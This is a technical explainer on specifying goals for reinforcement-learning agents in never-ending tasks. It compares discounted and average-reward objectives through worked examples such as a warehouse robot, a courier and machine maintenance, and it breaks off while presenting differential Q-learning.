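# Specifying Goals for Agents in Tasks That Never End

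## Tasks that end and tasks that do not

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to act in ways that earn a high numerical reward. The designer states the goal by choosing what earns reward. This is easy in chess, where the agent can get 1 for a win and 0 for anything else. But many tasks never end. A warehouse stays open, a network has to keep running, and a machine told to walk as far as possible can always take another step. Goals for these tasks are harder to state, partly because of the formal model that most of the field uses.

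That model is the Markov decision process. At each time step, the agent is in some state, which describes its situation, and picks an action. The environment, meaning everything outside the agent's direct control, then moves to a new state and returns a reward. The probability p(s′, r | s, a) is the chance of landing in state s′ with reward r after action a in state s. "Markov" means that these probabilities are assumed to depend only on the current state and action, so the state has to contain everything in the past that matters for the future. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state. For a warehouse robot, the state might hold its position, its battery level and the waiting orders, an action might be a choice of shelf, and the reward might be 1 for each order packed.

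The return is the sum of rewards from some moment on. If the interaction stops after T steps, the return from the start is R₁ + R₂ + … + R_T, and the best policy is the one with the highest expected return.

In an episodic task, the interaction is divided into separate runs, or episodes, that each end at a terminal state, such as checkmate, the exit of a maze or a crashed car. (A terminal state is unrelated to a "terminal goal", which is something wanted for its own sake.) In a continuing task, the interaction has no natural end. *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* (Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu, 2025) gives inventory management, content recommendation and portfolio management as examples, since no designer can reset the customers or the market.

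Whether a task ends is partly the designer's choice. When a walking robot falls, the designer can end the episode or apply a penalty and let the task continue. In one set of simulations by Wan and colleagues, a robot that fell lost 10 points and returned to its starting position, and the scoring continued. Agents trained on this continuing version scored higher on it than agents trained with the same algorithms on the episodic version. They moved in ways that earned more points but led to more falls.

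### What an ending gives the designer

Most obviously, a terminal state keeps the sum of rewards finite. If a task never ends, an agent that receives a reward of 1 per step and an agent that receives 2 both have an infinite return, so the total cannot rank them. The usual fixes are averaging the reward over steps and discounting, which shrinks a reward for each step of delay, but both have their own problems.

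An ending also marks success, which gives the total reward a meaning. In *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, Knox describes two common reward schemes whose returns are easy to interpret. If the agent gets −1 per step until it reaches a goal, the return is minus the time taken, and the best policy minimises the average time to the goal. If it gets 1 for winning and 0 otherwise, the expected return is the probability of winning. If the first scheme had no goal state, every policy would collect −1 per step forever.

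A reward function is also easier to check when the task ends. Knox's test is to rank finished runs as the people affected would rank them, then see whether the returns come out in the same order. Suppose a successful drive scores 10, staying parked scores 0 and a crash scores −50. These scores are in the right order, but a 90% chance of success with a 10% chance of a crash has an expected return of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4. That beats staying parked, and most people would not accept a crash on one trip in ten. The test finds this fault before anyone trains an agent. It works because each run is complete. In a continuing task, a record ends only because someone stopped observing, so a policy that never services its machinery can look excellent until the bearings fail.

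Endings also help agents learn because a reset follows each one. Wan and colleagues ran four standard algorithms on five simulated robots without resets, ten runs each of 3 million steps. On three of the robots (a swimmer, a humanoid that has to stand up, and a four-legged walker), no algorithm learned a reasonable policy in more than half of its runs. The researchers then sent the robot back to the start at random moments, with a probability between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000 per step. By their measure, the final reward rate on the swimmer improved by between 370% and 1,384% for three of the four algorithms.

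The researchers found two causes. The humanoid got stuck lying down and explored too little to get up. The swimmer, by contrast, kept drifting into unfamiliar states. One of its angles was unbounded and reached about −50 radians within the first million steps, so the learner kept receiving values it had never seen before. When the researchers wrapped the angles into a single turn, which doesn't change the physics, the same three algorithms improved by between 347% and 1,608% with no resets. At least some of the apparent difficulty of never-ending tasks therefore came from a poor description of the state, though the humanoid's problem has no such easy fix.

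### Upkeep, repetition and growth

Endless goals differ in what counts as doing well. Upkeep means keeping something as it is, as a thermostat keeps a room at 20 °C. Repetition means doing a finite job over and over, as a courier delivers a new batch of parcels every day. Growth without limit means increasing a quantity as much as possible, such as distance walked or money earned.

Upkeep has a perfect score, since a room cannot be closer to 20 °C than exactly 20 °C. The courier can clearly succeed at delivering each parcel, but the work as a whole has no such success point, so its natural measure is parcels delivered per day. Growth has neither a perfect score nor individual successes. A walker has no correct distance to cover, and after 100 km it is no nearer to being finished than when it set out. Real jobs mix these types (a delivery robot also has to keep its battery charged), but the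 differences affect what a designer can write down.

The difference between tasks that end and tasks that do not matters because "goal" can mean either a target state, which is a situation the agent is supposed to bring about, or a success metric, which is a quantity that scores how well things are going, whether or not any situation would complete the task. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, describes a formal version of the target state called the goal-conditioned Markov decision process. Its reward is 1 if the current state is the goal state and 0 otherwise, which is all a designer needs to specify the goal in a maze.

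A target state is not enough for an endless task. The thermostat has one, but reaching 20 °C at noon finishes nothing. Its success depends on how close the room stays to 20 °C all day, which is a metric. The courier's "everything delivered" is also a state, but it lasts only until the next van arrives. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) describes a simulated task with the same structure. When a ball pushes a cube to a marked spot, the agent earns 1 and the spot moves somewhere else. Each spot is a target state, yet the researchers scored the agent by how many spots it reached in 1,000 steps. The walker has no target state, and setting one at 100 km would give it a different goal that it could finish. A designer can always turn a target state into a metric by counting the steps spent in it, but cannot always turn a metric into a target state. A success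 metric is therefore the only form of goal available for all three kinds of task.

### Time limits that are not endings

Even when a task is endless, engineers usually split training into short runs so that the agent sees varied situations. *Learning to Locomote* (2020) gives 1,000 steps as the default limit in two widely used families of simulated walking tasks. Some of those tasks also have a natural end, such as a fall. It is easy to confuse the step limit with a natural end in code, and doing so changes what the agent learns.

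Most learning algorithms keep an estimate v(s) of the return to expect from each state s. After a step that gives reward r and leads to state s′, they move v(s) towards r + γ v(s′), the reward plus the discounted estimate of what follows, where the discount factor γ is a little below 1. At a real end nothing follows, so the target is r alone. If the software reports a time-out in the same way as a fall, the algorithm also uses r alone after a time-out, even though the task could have continued.

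If a walker earns 1 per step and never falls, then with γ = 0.99, walking forever is worth 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. On an ordinary step, the learner's target is 1 + 0.99 × 100 = 100. On the last step before the cut-off, the target is 1, though the walker may be in the same position as on a hundred earlier steps. The estimate for that position ends up between the two targets, which is wrong both for the endless task and for a task that really does stop on schedule.

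Pardo and colleagues showed the effect in a small grid with goals worth 50 and 20 in opposite corners. Each move carried a penalty of 1, and every episode stopped after three steps. An agent that treated the cut-off as an ordinary end learned to head for the nearest goal, even from squares where it could not get there in three steps. An agent that could see how much time was left walked to a goal within reach and otherwise stayed put, which is right if the world really lasts three steps. If the limit is only a training convenience, the agent should always head for the goal worth 50, and it did so when it kept counting the value of the state where the episode was cut off.

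Their one-legged hopping robot shows the same effect. When it was trained with a 300-step limit and a clock as an input, it learned to throw itself forward at the end of the run. This "photo finish" gains a little distance but would end in a fall if the run continued. When it was trained on 200-step pieces with the cut-off handled properly, it learned to hop for at least a million steps, or about two hours.

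The effect of handling time limits incorrectly varies in practice. *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) puts the gain from correct handling at about 10% to 20% of total reward, on both flat and rough ground, but adds that learning can succeed without it. *Learning to Locomote* reports the clearest improvements on the robots that reach the time limit most readily. Pardo and colleagues suggest several reasons why agents often cope anyway, including time limits so long that agents rarely reach them. The score may well understate the problem, though, because a robot that dives at the finish can score well over 300 steps and still be useless for the endless task.

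### Adding a constant to every reward

Whether a task ends can affect which choice is best. For example, a courier robot might have one parcel and two routes. The fast route takes 2 steps and earns a total reward of 4, because the parcel arrives a bit battered. The careful route takes 10 steps and earns 6. Delivery ends the episode and rewards are not discounted, so the careful route is better.

If we add a constant c to every reward, the fast route earns 4 + 2c and the careful one 6 + 10c, so the fast route is better whenever c is below −0.25. At c = −1 the agent takes the fast route, and at c = +1 it takes the careful one. But if the agent can also stand still for an original reward of 0, each step of standing still earns 1 at c = +1. Its best plan is then to stand still forever and never deliver the parcel.

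In the continuing version, a new parcel appears as soon as the robot delivers the previous one, and the score is the average reward per step. The fast route averages 2 per step, the careful route 0.6, and standing still 0. Adding c to the reward at every step raises all three averages by c, so their order never changes.

| Constant added | One parcel, fast (total) | One parcel, careful (total) | Endless parcels, fast (per step) | Endless parcels, careful (per step) |
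|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2 | −4 | 1 | −0.4 |
| 0 | 4 | 6 | 2 | 0.6 |
| +1 | 6 | 16 | 3 | 1.6 |

(The best route differs between the two versions even with nothing added. With endless parcels, the time saved on one goes into the next.)

*Extending Differential Temporal Difference Methods for Episodic Problems* (De Asis, Elsayed and He, 2026) explains that adding a constant c to every reward can change the ranking of policies in an episodic task because the constant's effect depends on how many steps remain, and the agent's choices change that number. Knox's condition for adding the constant safely is that every possible run from a given state has the same length, which endless runs satisfy. With discounting, the constant adds c/(1 − γ) to the value of every policy from every state, so the ranking again stays the same. These results for endless tasks assume that the agent keeps running.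 If it can switch itself off and collect nothing afterwards, the task effectively has a terminal state.

A terminal state behaves like a loop that gives a reward of 0 forever. Adding a constant to the reward at every step before termination leaves that loop unchanged, so it changes how attractive running is compared with being finished. De Asis and colleagues correct this in discounted tasks by shifting the loop's rewards too. If the designer subtracts b from every reward, giving the terminal state the value −b/(1 − γ) restores the original order of policies. The overall level of the reward is therefore part of the goal in an episodic task, because it affects how much each extra step adds to or subtracts from the return, whereas in a continuing task only the differences between rewards matter.

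Adding a constant to every reward doesn't change which policy is best, but it can make that policy harder to learn. *Reward Centering* (Naik, Wan et al., 2024) reports that standard discounted methods perform much worse on continuing tasks after such a shift. Wan and colleagues saw the same effect in every algorithm they tested. With γ = 0.99, a shift of 1 adds 100 to every value, and the learner has to estimate this large common offset before it can distinguish the small differences between actions. Subtracting a running estimate of the average reward from each reward removes the problem.

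### True reward and proxy reward

The courier example took its rewards as given, but a designer has to specify them. The true reward would express what the designer wants, while the proxy reward is the measurable one that the agent actually gets. A courier firm wants intact parcels to reach the right people, but it can measure only whether they were scanned at the door.

The gap can be large even when the proxy looks sensible. Knox gives the example of a car that earns +1 for each stretch of progress and −1 for a crash. Four stretches followed by a crash total +3, while staying parked earns 0, so crashing scores higher than staying parked. Researchers have used similar rewards. Of nine published reward functions for autonomous driving that allowed the comparison, seven gave a higher return to a drive that crashes halfway than to not setting off.

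A drive ends when the car arrives or crashes, so a person can catch a mistake in the reward function by adding up the rewards for the whole drive. An endless task never produces a complete total to check. The proxy reward may agree with the true reward over any period that a person has time to inspect, then diverge from it later. Continued optimisation of the proxy tends to widen the gap, a pattern known as Goodhart's law.

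## Adding up rewards that never stop

In an endless task, a policy that earns 1 per step and a policy that earns 2 both have an infinite return, even though the second is always ahead. A policy that earns nothing for a million steps and then 2 per step also has an infinite return. A policy that alternately gains 1 and loses 1 has no defined return, because its total keeps switching between 1 and 0. In *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning*, Dewanto and Gallagher (2021) therefore rule out comparing an infinite value with any other value, finite or infinite.

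Of the two usual fixes, averaging and discounting, discounting is the more popular.

### The discounted return and its horizon

The discounted return is R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …, where the discount factor γ is at least 0 and less than 1. Each further step of delay multiplies a reward's weight by γ. If the reward is always R, the series adds up to R/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99, the two policies above are worth 100 and 200, which puts them in the right order.

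The weights sum to 1/(1 − γ), which engineers call the effective horizon because it shows roughly how far ahead the agent looks. The horizon is 10 steps for γ = 0.9, 100 steps for 0.99 and 1,000 steps for 0.999. The weights shrink gradually, with no sharp cut-off at the horizon, so at γ = 0.99 a reward 100 steps away still counts for 37% of its value. Dewanto and Gallagher show that if no reward is larger than r_max, the rewards after the first τ steps add at most γ^τ · r_max/(1 − γ) to the return. At γ = 0.99, it takes 459 steps for this bound to fall below 1% of the largest possible return.

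The horizon is a number of steps, and a step can be any length of time. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) warns against confusing the discount factor, which is part of the objective, with the sampling interval. A robot that acts 50 times a second with γ = 0.99 has a horizon of 2 seconds. If an engineer slows the controller to 10 actions a second and leaves γ alone, the horizon becomes 10 seconds. The robot then has a different goal, even though the reward is unchanged. Keeping the 2-second horizon would require a γ of about 0.99⁵ ≈ 0.95.

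Shrinking later rewards guarantees a finite total only if the weights shrink fast enough. Hyperbolic discounting gives a reward t steps away a weight of 1/(1 + κt) for some positive κ, and these weights shrink so slowly that they add up to infinity.

### Discounting as a chance of stopping

A discount factor can also describe a task that might stop after any step. Suppose the task ends with probability 1 − γ after each step, whatever the agent does. The agent collects the first reward for certain, the second with probability γ, and the third with probability γ². Its expected undiscounted total is then R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …, which is the discounted return. At γ = 0.99, each step has a 1% chance of being the last, and the task lasts 100 steps on average.

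A small change makes the task endless again. Pla, Richard and colleagues (2026), in *On the Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Transition Look-Ahead*, use it in a proof about how hard it is to plan when an agent can see some of the future. Instead of ending, the task restarts. With probability 1 − γ the agent goes back to the starting state, and otherwise the task carries on as before. The run then splits into independent cycles with an average length of 1/(1 − γ) steps. The expected reward in one cycle is the discounted return v from the starting state, for the reason just given. By a standard result, the renewal–reward theorem, the long-run average reward is the expected reward per cycle divided by the expected length of a cycle:

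average reward with restarts = v ÷ [1/(1 − γ)] = (1 − γ)v

The factor (1 − γ) is the same for every policy, so the policy with the highest discounted return from the start also has the highest average reward in the restarting task. An agent that maximises discounted reward therefore behaves optimally in the restarting task, but the designer may have a different endless task in mind.

The difference matters when a policy has to give up reward now to earn more later. Suppose a factory can carry on earning 2 per step, or close for 150 steps to refit and earn 4 per step from then on. The refit doubles the long-run average reward. But at γ = 0.99, carrying on has a discounted value of 200, while refitting has a value of only 4 × 0.99¹⁵⁰ × 100 ≈ 89. Carrying on is the right choice for a factory that restarts at random, because about 78% of its cycles would end before the refit was finished. If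 the factory never restarts, discounting for restarts that don't occur makes it give up a permanent doubling of its income.

### A choice that flips with γ

*Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem* (Naik, Shariff and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the effect of γ with a task that has one choice. In state 0, going left earns a reward of 1 immediately, while going right earns 2 after five steps. Either way, the agent returns to state 0 and chooses again. If both loops take five steps and the reward of 2 comes on the fifth, going right earns an average of 0.4 per step and going left earns 0.2.

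With discounting, a trip to the left is worth 1 at the moment of choice. A trip to the right is worth 2γ⁴, because its reward comes on the fifth step, four steps later than the left trip's. Both trips take five steps, so repeating them forever multiplies both values by the same factor, 1/(1 − γ⁵). Going right is better if 2γ⁴ > 1, which means γ > (1/2)^(1/4) ≈ 0.84.

| γ | Value of always going left | Value of always going right | Better choice |
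|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.03 | 0.13 | Left |
| 0.8 | 1.49 | 1.22 | Left |
| 0.9 | 2.44 | 3.20 | Right |
| 0.99 | 20.4 | 39.2 | Right |

The best policy changes with γ, even though the environment and the rewards are the same in every row. Adding a constant to every reward in a continuing task did not change the best policy. So γ is part of the goal, and a designer who copies its value from someone else's code is deciding what the agent should pursue.

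No value of γ is safe for every task. If an agent chooses between two loops of equal length, and one gives twice the reward but d steps later, the agent prefers the larger reward only when γ is above 2^(−1/d). With γ = 0.99, it chooses the smaller reward once the extra delay reaches 69 steps. Every task with finitely many states and actions has a critical γ above which the best discounted policy also earns the highest long-run average reward. But the critical value depends on how long actions take to produce rewards, which the designer usually doesn't know in advance.

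### Does discounting define a best policy?

Naik and colleagues also make the stronger claim that discounted reinforcement learning in continuing tasks usually has no objective to maximise. They start from the standard definition, under which a policy is optimal if its discounted return from every state is at least as high as every other policy's. But one policy may do better than another from some states and worse from others. The definition doesn't rank such policies against each other, so it gives only a partial order.

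This does no harm if the agent can store a separate action for each state in a table. Bellman and Dreyfus proved in 1959 that some policy is then best from every state. But large tasks have far too many states for a table, so the agent has to use function approximation, which covers many states together with a formula, such as a neural network, that has a limited number of adjustable parameters. The agent then cannot represent every policy, and usually cannot represent the one that is best from every state. The designer would settle for the best policy the agent can represent, but the standard definition may not identify one.

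For example, suppose a warehouse robot alternates between aisle X and aisle Y. In X, turning left earns 1 and turning right earns nothing. In Y, turning right earns 1.1 and turning left earns nothing. The best policy is obviously to turn left in X and right in Y, but this robot's approximator cannot tell the aisles apart. With γ = 0.9, the values are:

| Policy | Value from X | Value from Y | Average reward per step |
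|---|---|---|---|
| Always left | 5.26 | 4.74 | 0.50 |
| Always right | 5.21 | 5.79 | 0.55 |
| Left in X, right in Y (out of reach) | 10.47 | 10.53 | 1.05 |

The more often the robot turns left, the better it does from aisle X and the worse it does from aisle Y. Choosing at random doesn't avoid this tradeoff. No policy available to the robot beats another from both aisles, so none is best.

A designer can avoid this problem by deciding where the agent starts. The objective becomes the discounted return averaged over the possible starting states, weighted by how likely each is. This gives each policy a single number, so the designer can rank them all. The approach is common. Dewanto and Gallagher give this average as the objective of discounted policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy's parameters step by step to raise its score, and *On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning for the Average-Reward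 Criterion* (2021) also treats the discounted objective as depending on the starting distribution. For the warehouse robot, always turning left is the best policy if it always starts in X, but always turning right is best if it starts in either aisle with equal probability.

Naik and colleagues rejected this objective because it gives "undue importance to the early part of an agent's lifetime". An agent in a continuing task may never return to its starting states and may spend its life in quite different ones. For the robot that starts in X, always turning left earns 0.05 more discounted reward, but the robot then earns 0.50 per step instead of 0.55 for as long as it runs. Weighting some other fixed set of states doesn't remove the problem, and the designer would also have to tell the agent which states they are.

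This answer is convincing for a robot that runs for years, but less so for one that returns to the depot every morning. Accepting it also means giving up part of the original claim, because discounted return from a starting state is a well-defined objective. The paper's title is therefore too strong if it is meant to cover this version. The remaining claim is narrower, that this objective is usually the wrong one for a task without an end.

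### Weighting states by the time spent in them

The weights could instead reflect where the agent actually spends its time. Each policy has a stationary distribution d(s), the long-run share of time that it spends in each state s. If r̄ is the policy's gain, or long-run average reward per step, then for every γ below 1:

(1 − γ) × Σ d(s) v(s) = r̄

To see why, suppose we draw the first state from d. The agent's state then still has the distribution d after every step, so the expected reward is r̄ at each step, and the discounted sum is r̄ + γr̄ + γ²r̄ + … = r̄/(1 − γ). The warehouse robot spends half its time in each aisle. If it always turns left, the weighted value is (5.26 + 4.74)/2 = 5.0, and multiplying by 1 − 0.9 gives 0.50, its average reward. If it always turns right, the same calculation gives 0.55.

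A designer who discounts future rewards and weights each state by the time the agent spends in it ends up ranking policies by their average reward, whatever the value of γ.

Ordinary discounted algorithms do not maximise average reward. *Optimizing the Long-Term Average Reward for Continuing MDPs* (2021) also stresses this point. Algorithms such as Q-learning estimate the value of each action in each state, then choose the action with the highest estimated value in the agent's current state. In the two-choice task with γ = 0.8, the weighted value over a whole loop is 1.0 for always going left and 2.0 for always going right. But from state 0 the values are 1.49 for left and 1.22 for right, so the algorithm goes left. The high values of the states just before the reward of 2 raise the weighted value of going right, but the algorithm compares the two options only from state 0, where that reward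 is still far off.

### When later rewards really are worth less

Sometimes a designer does care less about later rewards. Dewanto and Gallagher separate tasks in which γ describes something real from tasks in which engineers add it to keep the sums finite. They give two main kinds of real discounting, which come from the time value of rewards and from the risk that something outside the agent's control ends the task.

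Money is the clearest case of time value, because a firm can invest what it earns today. An interest rate i corresponds to γ = 1/(1 + i), so at 5% a year γ is about 0.952 per year. For an agent that acts once a day, γ is about 0.99987 per step, which gives a horizon of about 7,500 days, or 20 years. Rewards such as parcels delivered or hours without a network failure do not earn interest. Descause (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation in Continuing Tasks*, recalls Schwartz's early objection that discounting makes sense for capital, but most rewards have nothing to do with capital.

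The risk that the task will end justifies a constant γ only if that risk is the same at every step and the agent's actions don't affect it. The risk of a strike or a power cut might meet both conditions. But if an engine fails sooner when the agent runs it hard, the risk of failure has to be modeled as depending on the state and the action, because a constant γ would leave out a consequence that the agent should take into account.

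The values of γ that engineers use are often hard to justify as either a risk of shutdown or a preference for earlier rewards. If a robot acts once a second with γ = 0.99, the first interpretation implies a 1% chance of permanent shutdown every second, and the second makes a reward one hour away worth about 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ of the same reward now. No business has a breakdown rate or an interest rate like that, so the discount must be there for some other reason. Researchers also tend to judge the trained agent by its undiscounted reward, which suggests that they don't prefer earlier rewards themselves.

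### Discounting as a computing device

Discounting also makes learning easier. One standard way to compute values is to start with a guess and repeatedly replace each state's value with the highest available sum of the immediate reward and γ times the value of what follows. Each pass multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so the guesses converge on the correct values from any starting point. The error falls below 1% of its original size within 44 passes at γ = 0.9 and within 459 at γ = 0.99. Without discounting, the procedure may never converge.

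Dewanto and Gallagher give two more advantages of discounting. Average-reward methods require knowing or assuming whether every policy eventually settles into a single set of states that it keeps revisiting, whereas discounted methods work either way. A shorter horizon also makes estimates less noisy, because fewer random future events affect each one, but it biases them as measures of long-run performance. This effect can matter even for tasks that end. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that agents with neural networks generally perform more stably with γ below 1, even when the objective is undiscounted.

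These are good reasons to put γ in the algorithm even if no one prefers early rewards, and several researchers use it this way. *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* (2023) seeks policies with the best average reward by solving a discounted problem with γ above the critical value. *A Computationally Efficient Algorithm for Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward Linear MDPs* (2025) picks γ close enough to 1 that the discounted value, multiplied by 1 − γ, approximates the average reward.

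Choosing γ is difficult. On a small grid task, Dewanto and Gallagher found a critical value of about 0.83. Agents with a lower γ learned worse policies, and agents with a higher γ learned more slowly. The critical value changed with the number of states and the size of the rewards, even among tasks of the same type, so a γ that works on one task may fail on another.

It is less clear how much this matters in practice. Descause compared the two objectives on three continuing tasks: assigning customers to servers, running a factory that needs maintenance, and catching falling squares in a simple game. He tried 100 random parameter settings for each method, kept the best 30, and scored all of them by average reward. With simple linear approximators, the average-reward methods performed better in five of six comparisons. With neural networks, the two approaches were statistically indistinguishable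 on the customer and factory tasks, but the average-reward methods still performed better on the game.

Descause also tested an explanation close to the 2019 argument, that discounting suffers when an agent cannot tell states apart. He gave the agents tables and merged some of the states. The gap between the methods did not grow as he merged more, and on the customer task discounting improved. He suggests instead that average-reward values may be simpler functions, and so easier for a crude approximator to fit, though he checked this on only one task. His results support the advice to use average reward with simple approximators, but they don't show that the problem is an undefined "best policy".

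The two sides have since moved closer. Naik (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for Continuing Problems Using Average Reward*, keeps average reward as the goal but also improves discounted algorithms. He accepts that an agent that stores its values in a table can find the policy with the best average reward if γ is large enough. But γ may have to be arbitrarily close to 1, and the variance of methods like Q-learning grows as a power of 1/(1 − γ). In his experiments, discounted algorithms with reward centering did not get worse as γ approached 1. At γ = 1, they become average-reward algorithms.

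Researchers working on average reward still cite the 2019 paper approvingly. *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (2025) repeats its argument, and *Average-Reward Soft Actor-Critic* (2025) calls the discounted objective a "crutch" for optimising long-term average performance, though it acknowledges that few average-reward algorithms exist for deep neural networks. Teaching has changed less. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* still defines the return of a continuing task as the discounted sum, so engineers who follow it must choose a horizon even for a task that has none.

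## Average reward: how it is defined, computed and learned

Averaging counts every step equally, however late it comes, so there is no horizon to choose. But it needs its own equations, since the discounted ones rely on γ being below 1.

### The gain

For an agent that starts in state s and follows policy π, the gain, or long-run average reward per step, is

r̄(π, s) = limit, as n grows, of (1/n) × E[R₁ + R₂ + … + Rₙ]

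where E stands for the expected value. A second form is easier to calculate with, and it applies when the policy's long-run behaviour doesn't depend on where it starts. If d(s) is the share of time that the stationary distribution gives to state s, and r(s) is the expected reward for a step taken from s, then

r̄ = Σ d(s) r(s)

*A Differential Perspective on Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Rojas and Lee, 2025) gives both forms and the assumption needed to get from one to the other.

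Suppose a machine earns 10 per step while it works and breaks with probability 0.2 at each step. If the operator maintains it, it earns only 8 per step but breaks with probability 0.05. A repair takes one step, costs 20 and always succeeds. In the long run, the machine breaks as often as the operator repairs it, so without maintenance the share of steps it spends broken is 0.2 times the share it spends working. Since the two shares add up to 1, the machine works for 5/6 of the steps and is broken for 1/6.

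| Policy | Share of steps working | Share of steps broken | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never maintain | 83.3% | 16.7% | 10 × 0.833 − 20 × 0.167 = 5.00 |
| Always maintain | 95.2% | 4.8% | 8 × 0.952 − 20 × 0.048 = 6.67 |

Maintenance is the better policy, although it earns less on every step that the machine works.

### Differential values

The gain ranks whole policies, but it doesn't show which single decision is a mistake. For that the agent needs the differential value of each state, which is how much more reward it will collect in total, relative to the gain, by starting there:

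v(s) = E[(R₁ − r̄) + (R₂ − r̄) + (R₃ − r̄) + …]

Subtracting r̄ at every step is what keeps the sum from growing forever. (If a task cycles on a fixed schedule, the running total never settles, so v(s) is the long-run average of that total instead.) One equation, the average-reward version of the Bellman equation, links the gain to the differential values. With P(s′ | s) as the chance that the policy takes the agent from s to s′,

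v(s) = r(s) − r̄ + Σ P(s′ | s) v(s′)

The value of a state is the reward for the next step, minus what an average step earns, plus the value of wherever the agent lands. Adding the same number to every v(s) leaves the equation true, so it fixes only the differences between states. We can therefore set the value of the working machine to 0. Under constant maintenance, the broken machine's value is then

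v(broken) = −20 − 6.67 + 0 = −26.67

A breakdown lowers total reward by 26.67, of which 20 is for the repair and 6.67 is the average reward the machine would have earned in the step it loses. These values satisfy the equation for the working state: 8 − 6.67 + 0.95 × 0 + 0.05 × (−26.67) = 0.

Now suppose the operator skips maintenance once and goes back to maintaining afterwards. The same calculation gives

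10 − 6.67 + 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × (−26.67) = −2.00

Skipping is worse than maintaining by 2. It earns 2 more immediately, but it raises the chance of a breakdown by 0.15, which lowers the expected value of the next state by 0.15 × 26.67 = 4. An operator who always skips makes this mistake on every working step, which is 83.3% of all steps, and 0.833 × 2 = 1.67 equals the difference between the two gains. In general, the gap between two policies' gains is the average advantage of the second policy's actions, measured with the first policy's values and weighted by how often the second policy visits each state. In *Average-Reward Soft Actor-Critic*, Adamczyk and colleagues prove a version of this identity and use it to show that each update of their algorithm improves the policy.

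The calculation can also start from the policy of never maintaining, which has a gain of 5 and makes a broken machine worth −20 − 5 = −25. Maintaining once is then worth 8 − 5 + 0.05 × (−25) = 1.75, compared with 0 for carrying on. This is one round of policy iteration, which Howard introduced in 1960. The method computes the values of the current policy, switches to any action that scores higher, and repeats until none does. Here it stops after one switch. With these probabilities, maintenance is worthwhile whenever a repair costs more than 6.

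We set the working state's value to 0 only for convenience. If we instead choose the constant so that the values, weighted by the time spent in each state, average to zero, the working machine has a value of 1.27 and the broken one −25.40. With these values, the expected total reward over a long run of n steps from state s is about n × r̄ + v(s). After 100 steps, the maintained machine's expected total is about 668 if it started working and 641 if it started broken. The gap stays at 26.67 in longer runs.

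### When the gain depends on the start

The machine has the same gain from either state because it keeps passing through both. Under other policies, the gain can depend on the starting state. Suppose a courier robot can work from a north depot, where it earns 3 per step, or a south depot, where it earns 1. If its policy is to stay where it is, its gain is 3 if it starts in the north and 1 if it starts in the south.

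A policy is unichain if, from every starting state, it eventually settles into the same set of states and keeps revisiting them. A policy with two or more such sets, like the robot's, is multichain. If a multichain policy starts in a state that leads north with probability 0.7 and south with probability 0.3, its gain from there is 0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 1 = 2.4, although each run's long-run average is either 3 or 1.

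Unichain is a property of a policy. The matching property of a task is called communicating, and it means that for any two states some policy can get from one to the other. If a road joins the depots, the task is communicating, and the best achievable gain is 3 from both because the robot can always drive north. If the road closes, the best gain again depends on where the robot starts. Researchers usually assume the communicating property when they want to find the best policy and the unichain property when they only want to evaluate a given one. Belomestny, Gasnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning*, make the stronger assumption that the influence of the starting state decays exponentially under every policy. In the maintained machine, each step cuts that influence to a twentieth of what it was.

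How much a failed assumption matters depends on the task. In *Learning and Planning in Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes*, Wan, Naik and Sutton (2020) consider a task made of two sets of states with no path between them. They argue that a learning algorithm would have no trouble, because it would do its best in whichever set it found itself. The only difficulty is defining "best policy". Traps are a more serious problem. The simulated one-legged hopper cannot stand up once it has fallen, and an agent that learns by trial and error can discover this only by falling. Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu note that no algorithm can guarantee a good policy for such tasks. They built their reset-free tasks to be weakly communicating, which means that the agent may leave some states for good but cannot get trapped among the rest. To meet this condition, they widened the range of the four-legged walker's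 leg joints so that it could right itself after flipping over.

### Computing the best gain from a known model

If the designer knows all the probabilities, a computer can find the best policy by the same repeated updating as in the discounted case. Without a discount factor, though, the values climb by about r̄ on every pass and never settle. Relative value iteration, which White published in 1963, fixes this by subtracting a chosen reference state's new value from every state's value after each pass. The amount subtracted converges to the best gain.

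For the machine, with the working state as the reference and both values starting at 0, the passes go as follows.

| Pass | Best action when working | Amount subtracted (gain estimate) | Value of the broken state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Skip maintenance | 10.00 | −30.00 |
| 2 | Maintain | 6.50 | −26.50 |
| 3 | Maintain | 6.675 | −26.675 |
| 4 | Maintain | 6.666 | −26.666 |

On the first pass, the computer has no estimate of the loss from a breakdown, so skipping looks better. It finds the right policy on the second pass, and by the fourth the gain is correct to three significant figures.

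### Learning the gain from experience

An agent usually doesn't know the probabilities and has to estimate both the gain and the values from what happens to it. Schwartz's R-learning (1993) was one of the first algorithms to do this. The agent keeps a table Q(s, a) with an estimate for each action in each state, and a single number R̄ that estimates the gain. After it takes action a in state s, receives reward R and lands in s′, it makes two updates:

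1. Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [R − R̄ + max Q(s′, ·) − Q(s, a)]
2. R̄ ← R̄ + β [R + max Q(s′, ·) − max Q(s, ·) − R̄], but only if a was the action that the agent currently rates highest

Here max Q(s′, ·) is the value of the best-rated action in s′, and α and β are small step sizes. The second update is conditional because the agent sometimes tries other actions to learn about them, and those trials would distort the estimate. Schwartz gave no proof that the algorithm converges, and having to tune two step sizes is a known weakness.

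Differential Q-learning, which Wan, Naik and Sutton introduced, drops the condition and uses a single error for both updates:

1. δ = R − R̄ + max Q(s′, ·) − Q(s, a)
2. Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α δ
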